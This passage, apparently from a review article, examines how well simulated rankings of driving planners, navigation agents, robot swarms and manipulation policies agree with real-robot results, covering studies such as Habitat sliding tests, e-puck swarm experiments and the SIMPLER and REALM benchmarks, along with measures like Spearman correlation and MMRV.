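Distelzweig and colleagues tested five planners with eight kinds of traffic, on 1,000 busy scenes that require interaction and 1,000 drawn at random. One planner had learned by self-play, with copies of itself driving all the cars. Another was a hybrid that followed PDM-Closed's rules when they produced an acceptable path and otherwise used the self-play policy. A third used SMART to drive the test car.

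| Planner | Busy, self-play traffic | Busy, IDM traffic | Busy, SMART traffic | Random, IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 59.4 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 65.8 |
| Self-play | 59.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 58.8 |
| SMART | 33.3 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 47.7 |
| PDM-Closed | 29.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 63.7 |
| IDM | 20.5 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 55.2 |

The self-play planner ranked first only in self-play traffic, where it led by just 0.16 points. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that such policies overfit to the opponents they trained with. Self-play could plausibly do more harm here than in *Generals.io*, because driving isn't a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so the equilibrium guarantee doesn't apply. When two cars reach a narrow gap, either can go first as long as both drivers expect the same order. Copies of one policy can settle on a convention that human drivers don't share.

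The scores only partly support the conclusion. On the busy scenes, the self-play planner scored 35% lower among replayed cars than among other self-play cars, but PDM-Closed, which had no training opponents to overfit to, also dropped 29%. Much of the self-play planner's drop therefore seems to come from replayed traffic being harder for planners in general.

Apart from that 0.16-point lead, the five planners' ranking on the busy scenes was the same with all eight kinds of traffic. Their ranking on the random scenes didn't change with the traffic either. The choice of scenes mattered far more. With IDM traffic, PDM-Closed beat the self-play planner by 5 points on random scenes but got about half the self-play planner's score on busy ones. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, and in this benchmark a car that doesn't reach its goal scores zero. Even with realistic traffic, a developer who tests on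 the wrong mix of roads could choose the wrong planner.

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced IDM in *nuPlan-R* with a learned model other than SMART. It controls the cars most likely to interact with the planner, while the rest are replayed. They report that this traffic shows the advantages of learned planners in complex scenes better than IDM does. Hagedorn and colleagues' results with SMART only partly support this. On the hard scenes, planners trained by imitation lost 2.8 points on average when SMART replaced IDM, while rule-based planners lost 4.5. But the rule-based PDM-Closed still led PlanTF by 74 to 58, almost the same margin as with IDM traffic.

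Both groups have evidence that their traffic is more realistic than IDM. Over eight seconds, SMART's cars stayed within 0.75 metres of the recorded paths on average, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM. Peng and colleagues found that the pattern of times to a possible collision in their traffic was much closer to the recorded one than IDM's was. But the recorded drivers were reacting to a car driven by a person. A planner that brakes late or merges unusually creates situations that the recordings don't contain, and the learned traffic may not respond to them as people would. Neither group tested its planners on real roads, so there is no real-world ranking to compare with either simulated one.

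## What have tests on real robots shown?

Unlike the driving researchers, some robotics researchers have run the same agents in a simulator and on physical robots, so they can check the simulated ranking against the real one.

### Paired runs in one room

Kadian and colleagues tried to make their simulator match reality as closely as possible. They placed tall cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, in three layouts of increasing difficulty, and scanned each layout with a 3D camera to build a simulated copy. The robot, a LoCoBot about 60 cm tall, could move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees or stop. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of its goal.

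Each layout had five routes, and each of the nine agents drove every route three times on the robot and three times in the simulator, for 405 runs in each. The starting points, headings and goals were the same in both. The agents had trained only in simulated copies of other buildings, and they differed in their sensors and in the rules of their training simulator.

The researchers measured predictivity with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 when real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones and 0 when there is no such relation. The correlation for success rates was only 0.18 with the settings of a 2019 navigation contest. All but one of the agents succeeded in nearly all their simulated runs, so those results couldn't show which agent was best, even though success rates on the robot varied widely.

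Part of the cause was that agents could slide along obstacles in the simulator but not in the real room. Sliding also distorted the score for short paths, because the simulator measured each move as a straight line from start to end, even when it cut through an obstacle. An agent could therefore get credit for a path shorter than any the real robot could take. Many simulators and game engines allow sliding on purpose because it lets people steer smoothly.

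Kadian and colleagues then scored the same nine agents under 22 combinations of settings. Sliding was either on or off, and the random error in the robot's movements had eleven levels, from none up to the full amount in a model based on motion-capture measurements. The simulator best matched the robot with sliding off and no movement error. The contest settings also had no movement error, so the improvement came entirely from turning off sliding.

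| Agreement with the robot | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation, path score | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Reversed pairs, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

In the published path scores, switching off sliding corrected six of the nine reversals and created two new ones. This count treats one tied pair under each setting as a reversal, as the totals imply. The remaining reversals were also smaller. With sliding on, the worst one ranked an agent that scored 0.33 on the robot above one that scored 0.53. With sliding off, no reversed pair differed by more than 0.09 on the robot.

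### How far does the improvement extend?

The researchers chose the settings using the same robot runs that they used to report the improvement. The correlation of 0.844 is therefore for the best of 22 simulators on nine known agents, and it would probably be lower for new agents. This is the optimizer's curse, which applies to choosing simulators as well as agents. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because the researchers had discovered the sliding problem before they began the search and had a physical reason to expect that fixing it would help. They could have tested this by choosing the settings with some of the agents and measuring the correlation on the others.

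More surprisingly, adding movement error to the simulator made it worse at predicting the real robot's performance, even though real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of the error may not have matched the conditions in the room.

They also scored the agents in scans of other buildings, including homes, offices and hospitals. There, sliding had the opposite effect on the ranking. Excluding ties, 7 of the 36 pairs were reversed relative to their order on the robot with sliding on, and 15 with sliding off. The three agents trained with sliding account for much of this difference. They came third, fourth and sixth on the robot but ranked at the bottom in the other buildings when sliding was off, one of them tied with another agent.

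Those three agents might also do badly in real homes, since cluttered buildings may have more places to get stuck than a room with a few boxes. The robot drove in only one room, so the test doesn't show whether they would. A developer without a scan of the place where the agent will work should expect less from this correction than the correlation of 0.844 suggests.

Even in the copied room, the agreement depended on the quality of the scan. When the researchers removed 5% of the triangles that made up the simulated surfaces, the correlation fell by 23%.

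*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), a later study of robot arms and hands, found a larger effect from matching the test conditions. It compared simulated and real results on four tasks, using policies that learned from real demonstrations. Scores on CortexBench, a general simulated benchmark, had a correlation of −0.475 with real performance, so policies that did better on the benchmark tended to do worse on the robots. When the researchers built simulations that closely reflected the real set-up, the correlation rose to 0.895. They changed several conditions at once, so the two figures don't show which change mattered most.

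### Robot swarms that got stuck

The Habitat agents all used the same learning algorithm. Research on robot swarms lets us compare very different ways of producing agents, which swarm researchers usually call controllers.

Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, worked with 20 e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots, in a twelve-sided arena of 4.91 square metres. The swarm had five missions, such as foraging or gathering in a shelter. The researchers compared three kinds of controller:

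- Neural networks turned sensor readings directly into commands for the wheels. Four algorithms, in nine versions, produced them by artificial evolution, which repeatedly varies the networks and keeps those that score well in simulation.
- A method called Chocolate assembled prewritten behaviours, such as heading for a light, and rules for switching between them. It also used simulated scores to choose and tune these parts.
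- RandomWalk simply moved the robots at random and learned nothing.

Each method used the same simulator and the same number of simulated runs, and produced ten controllers for each mission. In simulation, the neural networks generally did about as well as Chocolate's controllers and sometimes better. On the robots, every neural-network method did significantly worse than Chocolate overall and only marginally better than RandomWalk. The ranking therefore reversed where the networks had done better in simulation.

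The small differences among the neural-network methods also disappeared on the robots. The advanced algorithms did no better than EvoStick, a basic version of the same approach, so choosing the best of the nine in simulation would not have improved real performance.

RandomWalk is a useful control because nobody had optimized it in the simulator. It performed almost equally well in simulation and on the robots, which suggests that the simulator was reasonably accurate for ordinary movement. The networks' performance dropped much more than Chocolate's between the same simulator and the robots, so their drop must have come largely from what they had learned in simulation.

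Hasselmann and colleagues attribute the clearest failure to what happened when robots touched each other or the walls. Simulated robots slipped past, much as the Habitat agents did, while the real ones got stuck and formed clusters. The real e-pucks also differed slightly in their sensors and motors, whereas the simulated ones were identical. As a result, swarms that moved in orderly circles in simulation followed irregular paths in the arena. All the methods used random noise and varied starting positions in training, but these usual precautions didn't prevent the problems.

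### Why the flexible controllers lost

The usual explanation comes from statistics. A very flexible curve can pass through every point in a set of measurements, including the errors, and may then predict new measurements badly. A straight line fits the original points less closely but may predict better. *AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2012) applied this idea to robots by limiting what a controller could learn.

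Their first version, Vanilla, had twelve modules: six behaviours and six conditions for switching between them. A controller could combine at most four behaviours, each with at most four ways out. EvoStick's network could adjust the speed of each wheel to small differences in the sensor readings. This gave evolution more ways to improve real performance, but also to exploit details that existed only in the simulator. In terms of the earlier decomposition, Vanilla's restrictions limit both real performance (R) and the gain (G), and they are worthwhile when they remove more of G than of R.

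Vanilla and EvoStick also used different optimization algorithms, so Vanilla might have had the better one. To check, Francesca and colleagues built FnnStick, which combined EvoStick's kind of network with Vanilla's algorithm. FnnStick never beat EvoStick in simulation or in a smaller set of robot tests, so Vanilla's advantage didn't come from a stronger algorithm.

Vanilla's result may still have come partly from what its modules do, not only from how few there are. All of its behaviours except stopping include obstacle avoidance, written by people who knew how robots behave. That is a large advantage when the main danger is getting stuck on a wall. A restricted set of badly chosen modules would presumably do worse.

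*An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) reports a second experiment, which tested both methods on five new tasks. Five swarm researchers each invented one of the tasks without knowing which modules Vanilla used, so nobody could choose tasks to suit it. The same researchers also designed controllers by hand, with four hours for each and no access to the robots. On the first day they could write any program they liked, and on the second they had to use Vanilla's modules.

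Over ten robot runs per task, the controllers that people built from modules ranked first and Vanilla second. EvoStick and the unrestricted human designs came last, with no significant difference between them. The human designers also suffered from the gap between simulator and robot, and they did better when they had less freedom. This fits the explanation, but the designers always did the restricted task second, so practice may have helped them.

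EvoStick beat Vanilla on one of the five tasks, in which the robots had to cover as large an area as possible while each stayed within 25 cm of a neighbour. On this task, Vanilla's performance dropped more than EvoStick's between simulation and the real arena. Always choosing the modular controller, Vanilla, would therefore have been a mistake on this task.

Researchers face a similar choice in home navigation, where a robot must find an object such as a bed in a building it has never seen. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022) contrasts end-to-end agents, which learn the whole process of turning camera images into movement, with modular agents, which divide the work among separate parts. An end-to-end agent can learn where objects tend to be, but it may need an enormous amount of practice. Some have trained on billions of simulated images, equivalent to 80 years of navigation.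 A modular agent can learn where to explore while other parts handle the rest of the navigation. By the same reasoning as for the swarms, this gives it fewer opportunities to learn behavior that exploits the simulator's errors.

### A second simulator in place of reality

If controllers fail on real robots because they have adapted too closely to one simulator, they should also fail in another simulator, even one that is no better than the first. Ligot and Birattari (2018) tested this prediction without real robots in *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*. They designed controllers in one simulator and scored them in an altered one, which they called a pseudo-reality. Scores fell, and some controllers changed places in the ranking.

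*Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, a longer version of the work by Ligot and Birattari, reports that scores fell in the altered simulator even though it was no more complex than the original. This challenges the common view that agents fail because reality is more complicated than a simulator. Ligot and Birattari had picked the altered simulator by trial and error to imitate earlier results with robots, which made its agreement with those results less convincing. They therefore repeated the test with many simulators drawn at random from a range around the original, and found the same effect.

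*On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) tested whether such a simulator could predict the order of new controllers on real robots. The study collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, covering 18 design methods and 45 missions. All had been designed in the same simulator and tested on e-pucks. Ligot and Birattari formed 43,520 pairs of controllers and checked how often each simulator correctly predicted which of the two had done better on the robots.

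| Pairs compared | Original simulator | Altered simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 47% | 54% |
| Controllers of the same kind | 45% | 46% |
| Controllers of different kinds | 51% | 67% |

The controllers were of three kinds: neural networks, controllers built from modules, and designs by people. When two controllers were of different kinds, the original simulator predicted the better one hardly more often than a coin toss would, while the altered simulator was right two times in three. Neither simulator helped to rank controllers of the same kind, which tend to perform similarly on the robots. A developer who chose by the original simulator would have lost 26% of the better controller's real performance on average, compared with 22% for the altered simulator.

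These percentages probably understate how well the simulators predict performance, because most of the controllers had only one run on the robots. When luck decides which of two similar controllers does better, even a perfect forecast of their average performance will often look wrong. But luck doesn't explain why the altered simulator did better, since the researchers judged both simulators against the same runs.

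The original simulator predicted the individual scores of neural networks much less accurately than those of controllers built from modules. Its typical error was about five times the real score for networks and about a third of the real score for modular controllers. The altered simulator reduced the typical error for networks to about the size of the real score, which is still poor.

Ligot and Birattari also tested whether the altered simulator was more realistic than the original, and found no clear evidence that it was. They designed 80 new controllers, half in each simulator, and ran them all on robots. If the altered simulator were closer to reality, controllers designed in it should have lost less performance on the robots. EvoStick's controllers lost 81% of their simulated performance when designed in the original simulator and 86% when designed in the altered one. Chocolate's lost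 29% and 25%. Neither difference is larger than the uncertainty in the estimates, and the controllers from the altered simulator performed no better on the robots.

The altered simulator was useful mainly because the controllers hadn't trained in it. Suppose a developer has no real trials and two simulators that give conflicting results. If the agents trained in only one of them, there is some reason to give the other more weight, provided it is about equally accurate, because scores from the training simulator include whatever the agents gained by learning to exploit its flaws.

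The choice of alteration still matters. Ligot and Birattari found that a single simulator drawn at random from their range correctly predicted the better controller only 51% of the time, while the median score across 30 of them did so 53% of the time. Using 500 was worse than using 30, for unclear reasons. All this swarm evidence comes from one research group in Brussels, which works with one type of robot and developed the modular methods that did well. Other groups would need to repeat the tests with other robots to show how general the effect is.

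### Training under harder conditions

A developer can also try to keep agents from adapting to one simulator by varying the simulator during training, a method called domain randomization. OpenAI used it to train a robot hand to turn an object in its fingers. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes five policies trained under different conditions. One trained with every source of variation. Three each lacked one group: noise in the observations, random changes to the physics, or effects that the basic simulator leaves out. The fifth trained in the basic simulator with no variation.

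Policies in the easier simulators learned faster, so a developer who compared the five policies after equal practice, each in its own simulator, would have favoured the easy conditions. But the researchers conclude from tests on the physical hand that the added variation was vital for transfer. The benefit of noisy observations was less clear, but they kept the noise because it mattered once they combined the policy with a separate vision system. They show only one training run for each condition but report that repeated runs usually gave almost the same result.

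The training curves come from five different simulators, so they don't show a reversal on a common test. Kadian and colleagues' data come closer to showing one. For each sensor type, they trained one agent with half the modelled movement error and one with all of it, both with sliding turned off. The table compares the agents' path scores on the robot with their scores in scans of other buildings, where every agent was tested without sliding or movement error.

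| Sensor | Buildings, half error | Buildings, full error | Robot, half error | Robot, full error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Estimated depth | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Colour camera | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The agent with the harder training did better on the robot in all three pairs, by 0.11 to 0.15, but did worse in two of the three in the simulated buildings. It also did better in all three pairs in the simulated copy of the robot's own room, so the two reversals may reflect the difference between buildings as much as the difference between simulation and reality. Each condition had only one agent, and another training run might have turned out differently.

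Predictivity fell when the researchers added the same movement error to the test. A constraint can apparently be too inaccurate to rank finished agents but still useful in training, where it only has to stop agents from relying on perfectly precise movements.

### When less detail works better

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Sim2Real* that less detailed simulators are better for training robots to navigate in the real world. They compared levels of detail in two simulators, Habitat and iGibson, with three four-legged robots, and also ran real-world tests. Adding detail to the physics didn't help the agents learn.

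One reason was speed. A simulator that calculates the forces on every leg takes much longer per step than one that just moves the robot to its next position. In ten days of training, an agent gets 864 million steps of practice at 1,000 steps a second, but only 43 million at 50 steps a second. For comparison, each of Kadian and colleagues' agents trained for 500 million steps. The agent from the slow simulator may do worse on the robot because it has practised less, even if everything it learned was correct.

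The other reason was that the detailed physics was still wrong, and the agents overfitted to its errors. A simulated leg can slip or push off the ground in ways that a real one can't, and each added detail may introduce another error for agents to exploit. An agent that never controls the legs can't learn to exploit errors in how they move.

Truong and colleagues had more success with simple models of the robot's motion based on measurements of the real machine. Such a model can leave out the legs and still accurately predict where the robot ends up after a command, which is the information a navigation agent needs. So their "lower fidelity" means less detail, not necessarily less accuracy in what affects the task. Switching off sliding in Habitat was a similar change, since it corrected what happens on contact without simulating the forces involved.

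Their finding counts against the claim that more realism always helps, but it concerns how well agents learn, not whether a simple simulator is better at ranking trained agents. Speed matters much less for ranking, because a test needs far fewer steps than training. Kadian and colleagues could score their agents in under a minute, so a simulator a hundred times slower would have needed less than two hours, still far less than the robot trials. A developer could therefore train agents in a fast, simple simulator and compare them in a detailed one that the agents have never had the chance to exploit.

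## How is agreement between simulated and real rankings measured, and how good is it now?

Robotics researchers usually summarize a paired test with a single number, most often a correlation. The common measures differ in which mistakes they count and how heavily they weight them, and none directly measures what a developer loses by deploying the policy ranked highest in simulation.

The Habitat agents and most of the swarm controllers were developed in simulation and then moved to robots. In most of the recent studies below, the policies instead learned from recordings of real robots and were run in the simulator only for testing, so they could not learn to exploit its flaws.

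### Four measures

Let R be a policy's real score and S its simulated score, with n policies in the comparison. Pearson's correlation coefficient, which Kadian and colleagues used for the Habitat agents, measures how close the pairs of scores come to a straight line:

r = Σ(S − mean S)(R − mean R) / √[Σ(S − mean S)² × Σ(R − mean R)²]

It runs from −1 to 1, and a simulator that halves every success rate still gets 1.

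Spearman's rank correlation applies the same idea to ranks instead of scores. If there are no ties, and d is the difference between a policy's simulated and real rank, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the simulator puts in the real order. Nishizawa and colleagues leave out pairs that tie in reality and count a simulated tie as a mistake:

accuracy = (pairs where the simulated and real leads have the same sign) / (pairs with different real scores)

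Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV) comes from *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, which also introduced a set of simulated test scenes called SIMPLER. The measure weights each wrongly ordered pair by the real gap between its members:

violation(i, j) = |R(i) − R(j)| if the simulator orders i and j wrongly, otherwise 0

MMRV = (1/n) × Σ over i of [the largest violation(i, j) over all j]

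MMRV is calculated by finding the most serious misordering involving each policy, then averaging these over all the policies. It is 0 when every pair is in the right order. If two policies tie in the simulator but not in reality, the formula records a violation only for the worse one.

### One example, four verdicts

Suppose four policies have real success rates of 0.80, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.20. One simulator swaps the scores of the top two, and another swaps the middle two. A third gets the order right but scores three of them far too low.

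| | Real | Top two swapped | Middle two swapped | Distorted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Worst | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Pearson | | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Spearman | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pairwise accuracy | | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| MMRV | | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0 |

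Pearson's coefficient is lowest for the only simulator that ranks every policy correctly, because any departure from a straight line lowers it. Spearman's coefficient and pairwise accuracy are the same for the two swaps, although one is between policies 5 points apart and the other between policies 25 points apart. MMRV is five times as large for the 25-point swap. In each case, the gap is the largest violation for both swapped policies, so MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05)/4 = 0.025 for the smaller gap and (0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125 for the larger.

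But a developer who deploys only the top policy would prefer the simulator with the higher MMRV. Swapping the middle two policies doesn't change which one is deployed, while swapping the top two lowers real success by 5 points. None of the four measures gives extra weight to the top of the ranking.

All four measures also depend on which policies are compared. Suppose the developer adds four policies that succeed only 1% to 4% of the time, both on the robot and in the simulator that swaps the middle two original policies. Pearson's coefficient rises from 0.72 to 0.92, Spearman's rises from 0.80 to 0.98, and MMRV halves to 0.0625, even though the simulator still swaps the same two policies.

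### Luck in the real trials

These measures treat the real scores as the truth, but those scores come from a limited number of runs. Suppose two policies truly succeed 60% and 50% of the time, and the robot runs each 20 times. The worse policy will score higher about 21% of the time, and the two will tie about 10% of the time. If the developer breaks ties by tossing a coin, the worse policy will win about a quarter of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 130 runs of each policy.

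A perfect simulator would therefore appear to make mistakes. In a study with many pairs like this one, a simulator that always ranked the better policy first would have a measured pairwise accuracy of only about 76%, excluding ties in the real results.

MMRV reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Luck mostly reorders policies with similar success rates, and MMRV gives those reversals little weight. But if two policies both have a true success rate of 50%, their measured rates will differ by 13 percentage points on average when each is run 20 times. A simulator has an even chance of ranking them the other way, so its expected MMRV is about 0.06 even though the policies are equally good. Repeating the whole set of robot trials would show how often luck alone changes the order, but few studies have the resources to do that.

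The one reversal that Nishizawa and colleagues found in their nine comparisons may be an accident of this kind. The two policies, which picked up and placed a cup, succeeded in eight and seven of 20 real runs each, or 40% and 35%. If those were the true rates, 20 new runs of each policy would put the second ahead about 31% of the time.

The simulator was still badly wrong about one of the two, since it gave them success rates of 37.5% and 73.75%. Across all nine comparisons, its success rates differed from the real ones by 31 percentage points on average, but it still matched the real order in eight of them.

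Chance may have produced some of the agreements as well as some of the disagreements. In one comparison that the researchers counted as correct, the two policies succeeded in 15 and 14 of 80 simulated runs. The nine comparisons are weaker evidence than nine unrelated pairs would be, because they involve only three pairs of policies, one per task, each tested in three workplaces.

### SIMPLER on new policies

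*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* starts from the premise that a simulator only has to be realistic enough for better policies to score higher, not an exact copy of the real scene. The researchers concentrated on errors in the arm's movement and in the images. To correct the movement, they replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the hand followed the recorded path. To correct the images, they put real photographs behind the simulated objects and covered the objects with textures from photographs.

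They then compared several policies, including RT-1-X and Octo, on two kinds of robot arm over about 1,500 test episodes. They report that simulated and real performance correlated strongly, and that changed conditions affected the policies similarly in simulation and on the real robots.

A later test of SIMPLER with different policies was less favourable. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared SIMPLER with two newer simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM, using five vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Each policy attempted nine tabletop tasks under four kinds of variation: scene appearance, layout, instruction wording and the objects to be handled. The study included 1,115 runs on a real arm and 11,800 in simulation.

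The table averages each measure over the four kinds of change, or over three for SIMPLER, which had no tests with new objects. The last column, counted from the published rankings, shows how many rankings had the same winner in the simulator and on the robot.

| Simulator | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV | Right winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.700 | 0.030 | 3 of 4 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.060 | 3 of 4 |
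| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.128 | 2 of 3 |

This shows that a simulator's record with one set of policies and robots may not hold for another. It doesn't show that the 2024 results were wrong, because the later study used different policies and tasks, and a different robot from the two that SIMPLER was built to match.

The averages are also a poor guide to whether a simulator ranks the best policy first. SIMPLER had a Spearman coefficient of only 0.2 when the wording of the instruction changed, but it still ranked the right policy first. REALM had a higher coefficient, 0.6, when the look of the scene changed, but it ranked the wrong policy first.

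### What improved the agreement?

The comparison attributes REALM's lead to its visual and physical realism and to the way changes in conditions affect the policies. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most on average, followed by new layouts. Changes in wording and appearance mattered less. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena new layouts hurt performance far more than new objects did.

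This comparison is suggestive at best, because it covers only three simulators. They also differ in their physics engines, images and scenes, so it can't isolate the effect of any one feature. In a small test, the researchers replaced the banana in one REALM task with five other objects, from a carrot to a hot dog, and briefly retrained the policies for each. The success rates changed but the order of the policies didn't, so a mismatch between the real and simulated objects probably wasn't the main cause of wrong rankings in that task.

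The largest measured improvement in agreement came from fine-tuning each policy on a few demonstrations recorded in REALM, without changing the simulator. When the researchers tested the policies there again, Spearman's coefficient rose from 0.700 to 0.875, Pearson's rose from 0.785 to 0.878, and MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015. Their explanation is that an unadapted policy may fail in a simulator merely because the images look unfamiliar, which affects some policies more than others, and that a little fine-tuning removes this disadvantage.

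Fine-tuning on ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement. With 20, the ranking was still reasonable, but the simulator represented the effects of changed conditions less accurately than it had before any fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks.

These gains are small compared with the chance variation in the real trials. Each policy had about 45 real runs for each kind of change, so two equally good policies with success rates near 50% would typically differ by around 10 points. With five policies, an MMRV of 0.030 equals misordering one pair that is 7.5 points apart, and 0.015 equals misordering one pair 3.75 points apart. The optimizer's curse applies here too, because the researchers compared several amounts of fine-tuning against the same robot results.

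### Damage to the simulated scene

Nishizawa and colleagues tested how sensitive a ranking is to the simulator's images. They cut holes in the simulated ceilings, added floating specks above the table or warped the table's surface, without changing the physics or the objects. They also rebuilt the scenes from narrower or fewer images. They ran each policy 80 times in simulation under each condition.

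| Simulated scene | Comparisons that matched the robot, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 8 |
| Warped table surface | 8 |
| Narrower images | 8 |
| Hole in the ceiling (each of two sizes) | 7 |
| Floating specks (each of three heights) | 7 |
| One continuous 30% of images missing | 7 |
| Random 30% of images missing | 6 |

The additional errors occurred in only two comparisons, both in the same workplace. One was the task of placing a roll of tape in a box, where the policies had 15 and 14 successes. A small hole in the ceiling changed those counts to 1 and 9, a statistically significant lead for the wrong policy. The ceiling has nothing to do with the task, but the policies use wide-angle cameras on the robot's wrists, which capture much of the room beyond the table.

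Damage could also weaken a correct ranking without reversing it. In one task with a pen, a larger hole reduced the lead in successes from 25–1 to 7–4.

The researchers tried five automatic methods of spotting unreliable scenes from image quality, and none did better than assuming that every ranking was reliable. The best method was right in 32 of 45 cases, while that assumption would have been right in 35.

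### Scenes built from video

Several other papers from 2026 report close agreement between simulated and real results. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a video of a real scene into a simulated one, estimating the mass and friction of its objects. The paper compares policies on seven tasks, such as stacking dishes and putting fruit on a plate. Five policies attempted the four easier tasks without extra training. Three policies, each fine-tuned on 50 real demonstrations per task, attempted the harder ones.

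*H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods that learn partly from videos of people. Each method was trained twice for each task, once with simulated robot demonstrations and once with real ones. The simulated and real scores therefore belong to different policies, and the test shows whether a ranking of training methods carries over from simulation to real robots.

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) replaces the physics engine with a world model, a neural network trained on recordings of a real robot to predict the next camera image from recent images and actions. A policy can then act on the predicted images as if they came from a camera. The paper models six real tasks, including ones with rope and piles of small objects. It reports a strong correlation between simulated and real performance across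 tasks and training checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved partway through training.

| Study | Compared per task | Tasks | Real runs | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, with REALM | 5 policies | 9 | 1,115 | Spearman 0.700, MMRV 0.030 |
| Nishizawa and colleagues | 2 policies | 3, in 3 workplaces | 360 | 8 of 9 pairs |
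| Ranawaka and colleagues | 3 or 5 policies | 7 | about 725 (inferred) | Pearson 0.911, MMRV 0.018 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 4 methods | 4 | not stated | Pearson 0.894, MMRV 0.060 |

The figure of 725 assumes 25 runs for each policy-task pair, which would explain why every robot success rate in that comparison is a multiple of 4%. The studies used different policies, tasks and ways of averaging, so the last column can't be used to rank them against each other.

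### Do easy comparisons produce the high figures?

Xiao and colleagues calculated their correlation over all 16 combinations of method and task, so it partly reflects how much the tasks differed in difficulty. In their simulated results, the four methods averaged 65% success at putting a mug on a plate but only 13% at fitting a ring over a peg. Based on the published rates, differences between tasks account for about 73% of the variation in these results. A forecast that gave every method the task's average score would therefore still have a correlation of 0.85 with them, even though it would contain no information about which method is best.

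The researchers pooled the tasks because a correlation over four methods is unstable. They calculated MMRV separately for each task, which avoids the problem. It was 0 for the mug task, below 0.04 for the ring and for putting several toys in a box, and 0.171 for stacking bowls. In the stacking task, the simulator ranked the average method in the wrong order with another that scored 17 points higher or lower on the robot.

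One method, AMPLIFY, caused most of the error, and leaving it out reduced the overall MMRV from 0.060 to 0.007. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AMPLIFY depends on smooth demonstrations. A motion planner produced the demonstrations in simulation, while people produced the ones on the real arm, which were less smooth. This explanation is plausible, but a developer with only the simulated results would not have known which method to leave out.

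Comparing checkpoints of a single model raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds 5%, 30%, 55% and 80% of the time at four stages of training. Almost any usable simulator would show that progress and have a correlation near 1. Such a simulator would help a developer decide when to stop training, one of the uses Wang and colleagues have in mind. But the high correlation wouldn't show that the simulator can distinguish between two finished models with success rates of 78% and 82%.

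Ranawaka and colleagues calculated a correlation for each task and then averaged them, so differences between tasks can't inflate their result. But three of the seven correlations are based on only three policies each. One of these, for stacking dishes, was 0.883, and three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed scores would have a correlation at least that high about 16% of the time.

### Agreement among the best policies

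The four tasks with five policies allow a better test. The highest correlation, 0.995, came from putting a marker in a cup.

| Policy | Marker in cup, robot | Marker in cup, simulator | Cup in bowl, robot | Cup in bowl, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92% | 88% | 100% | 92% |
| DreamZero | 88% | 80% | 100% | 92% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 88% | 88% | 92% | 92% |
| π0 | 40% | 40% | 88% | 56% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 28% | 28% | 68% | 40% |

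In the marker task, three policies did well and two did badly, and the simulator separated the groups almost perfectly. Among the best three, the correlation fell to 0.5. In the task of putting a cup in a bowl, the simulator gave the best three the same score, so it couldn't help a developer choose between them.

That is a limited failure, because these policies also performed almost equally well on the robot. A developer who picked any of the top three in either task would have lost at most 8 points. A 4-point difference on the robot is one run out of 25, so the robot trials didn't clearly separate the leaders either.

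The best policy was also easy to pick, because π0.5 was best or tied for best on the robot in all seven tasks. A developer who always picked it would have done as well without running a simulation. The same was nearly true in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*. REALM and VLA-Arena ranked π0.5 first under every kind of change, and it was first in the real tests under three of the four. A harder test would use policies whose order on the robot changes from task to task, and check whether their order in simulation changes the same way.

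### Is a large simulated lead informative?

Developers of these simulators don't claim that simulation can replace robot trials. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* presents simulated testing as a cheap way to decide what to work on next, with real tests still necessary. On this view, it matters little that a simulator can't separate policies that perform almost equally well, as long as a large lead in simulation usually means a lead on real robots.

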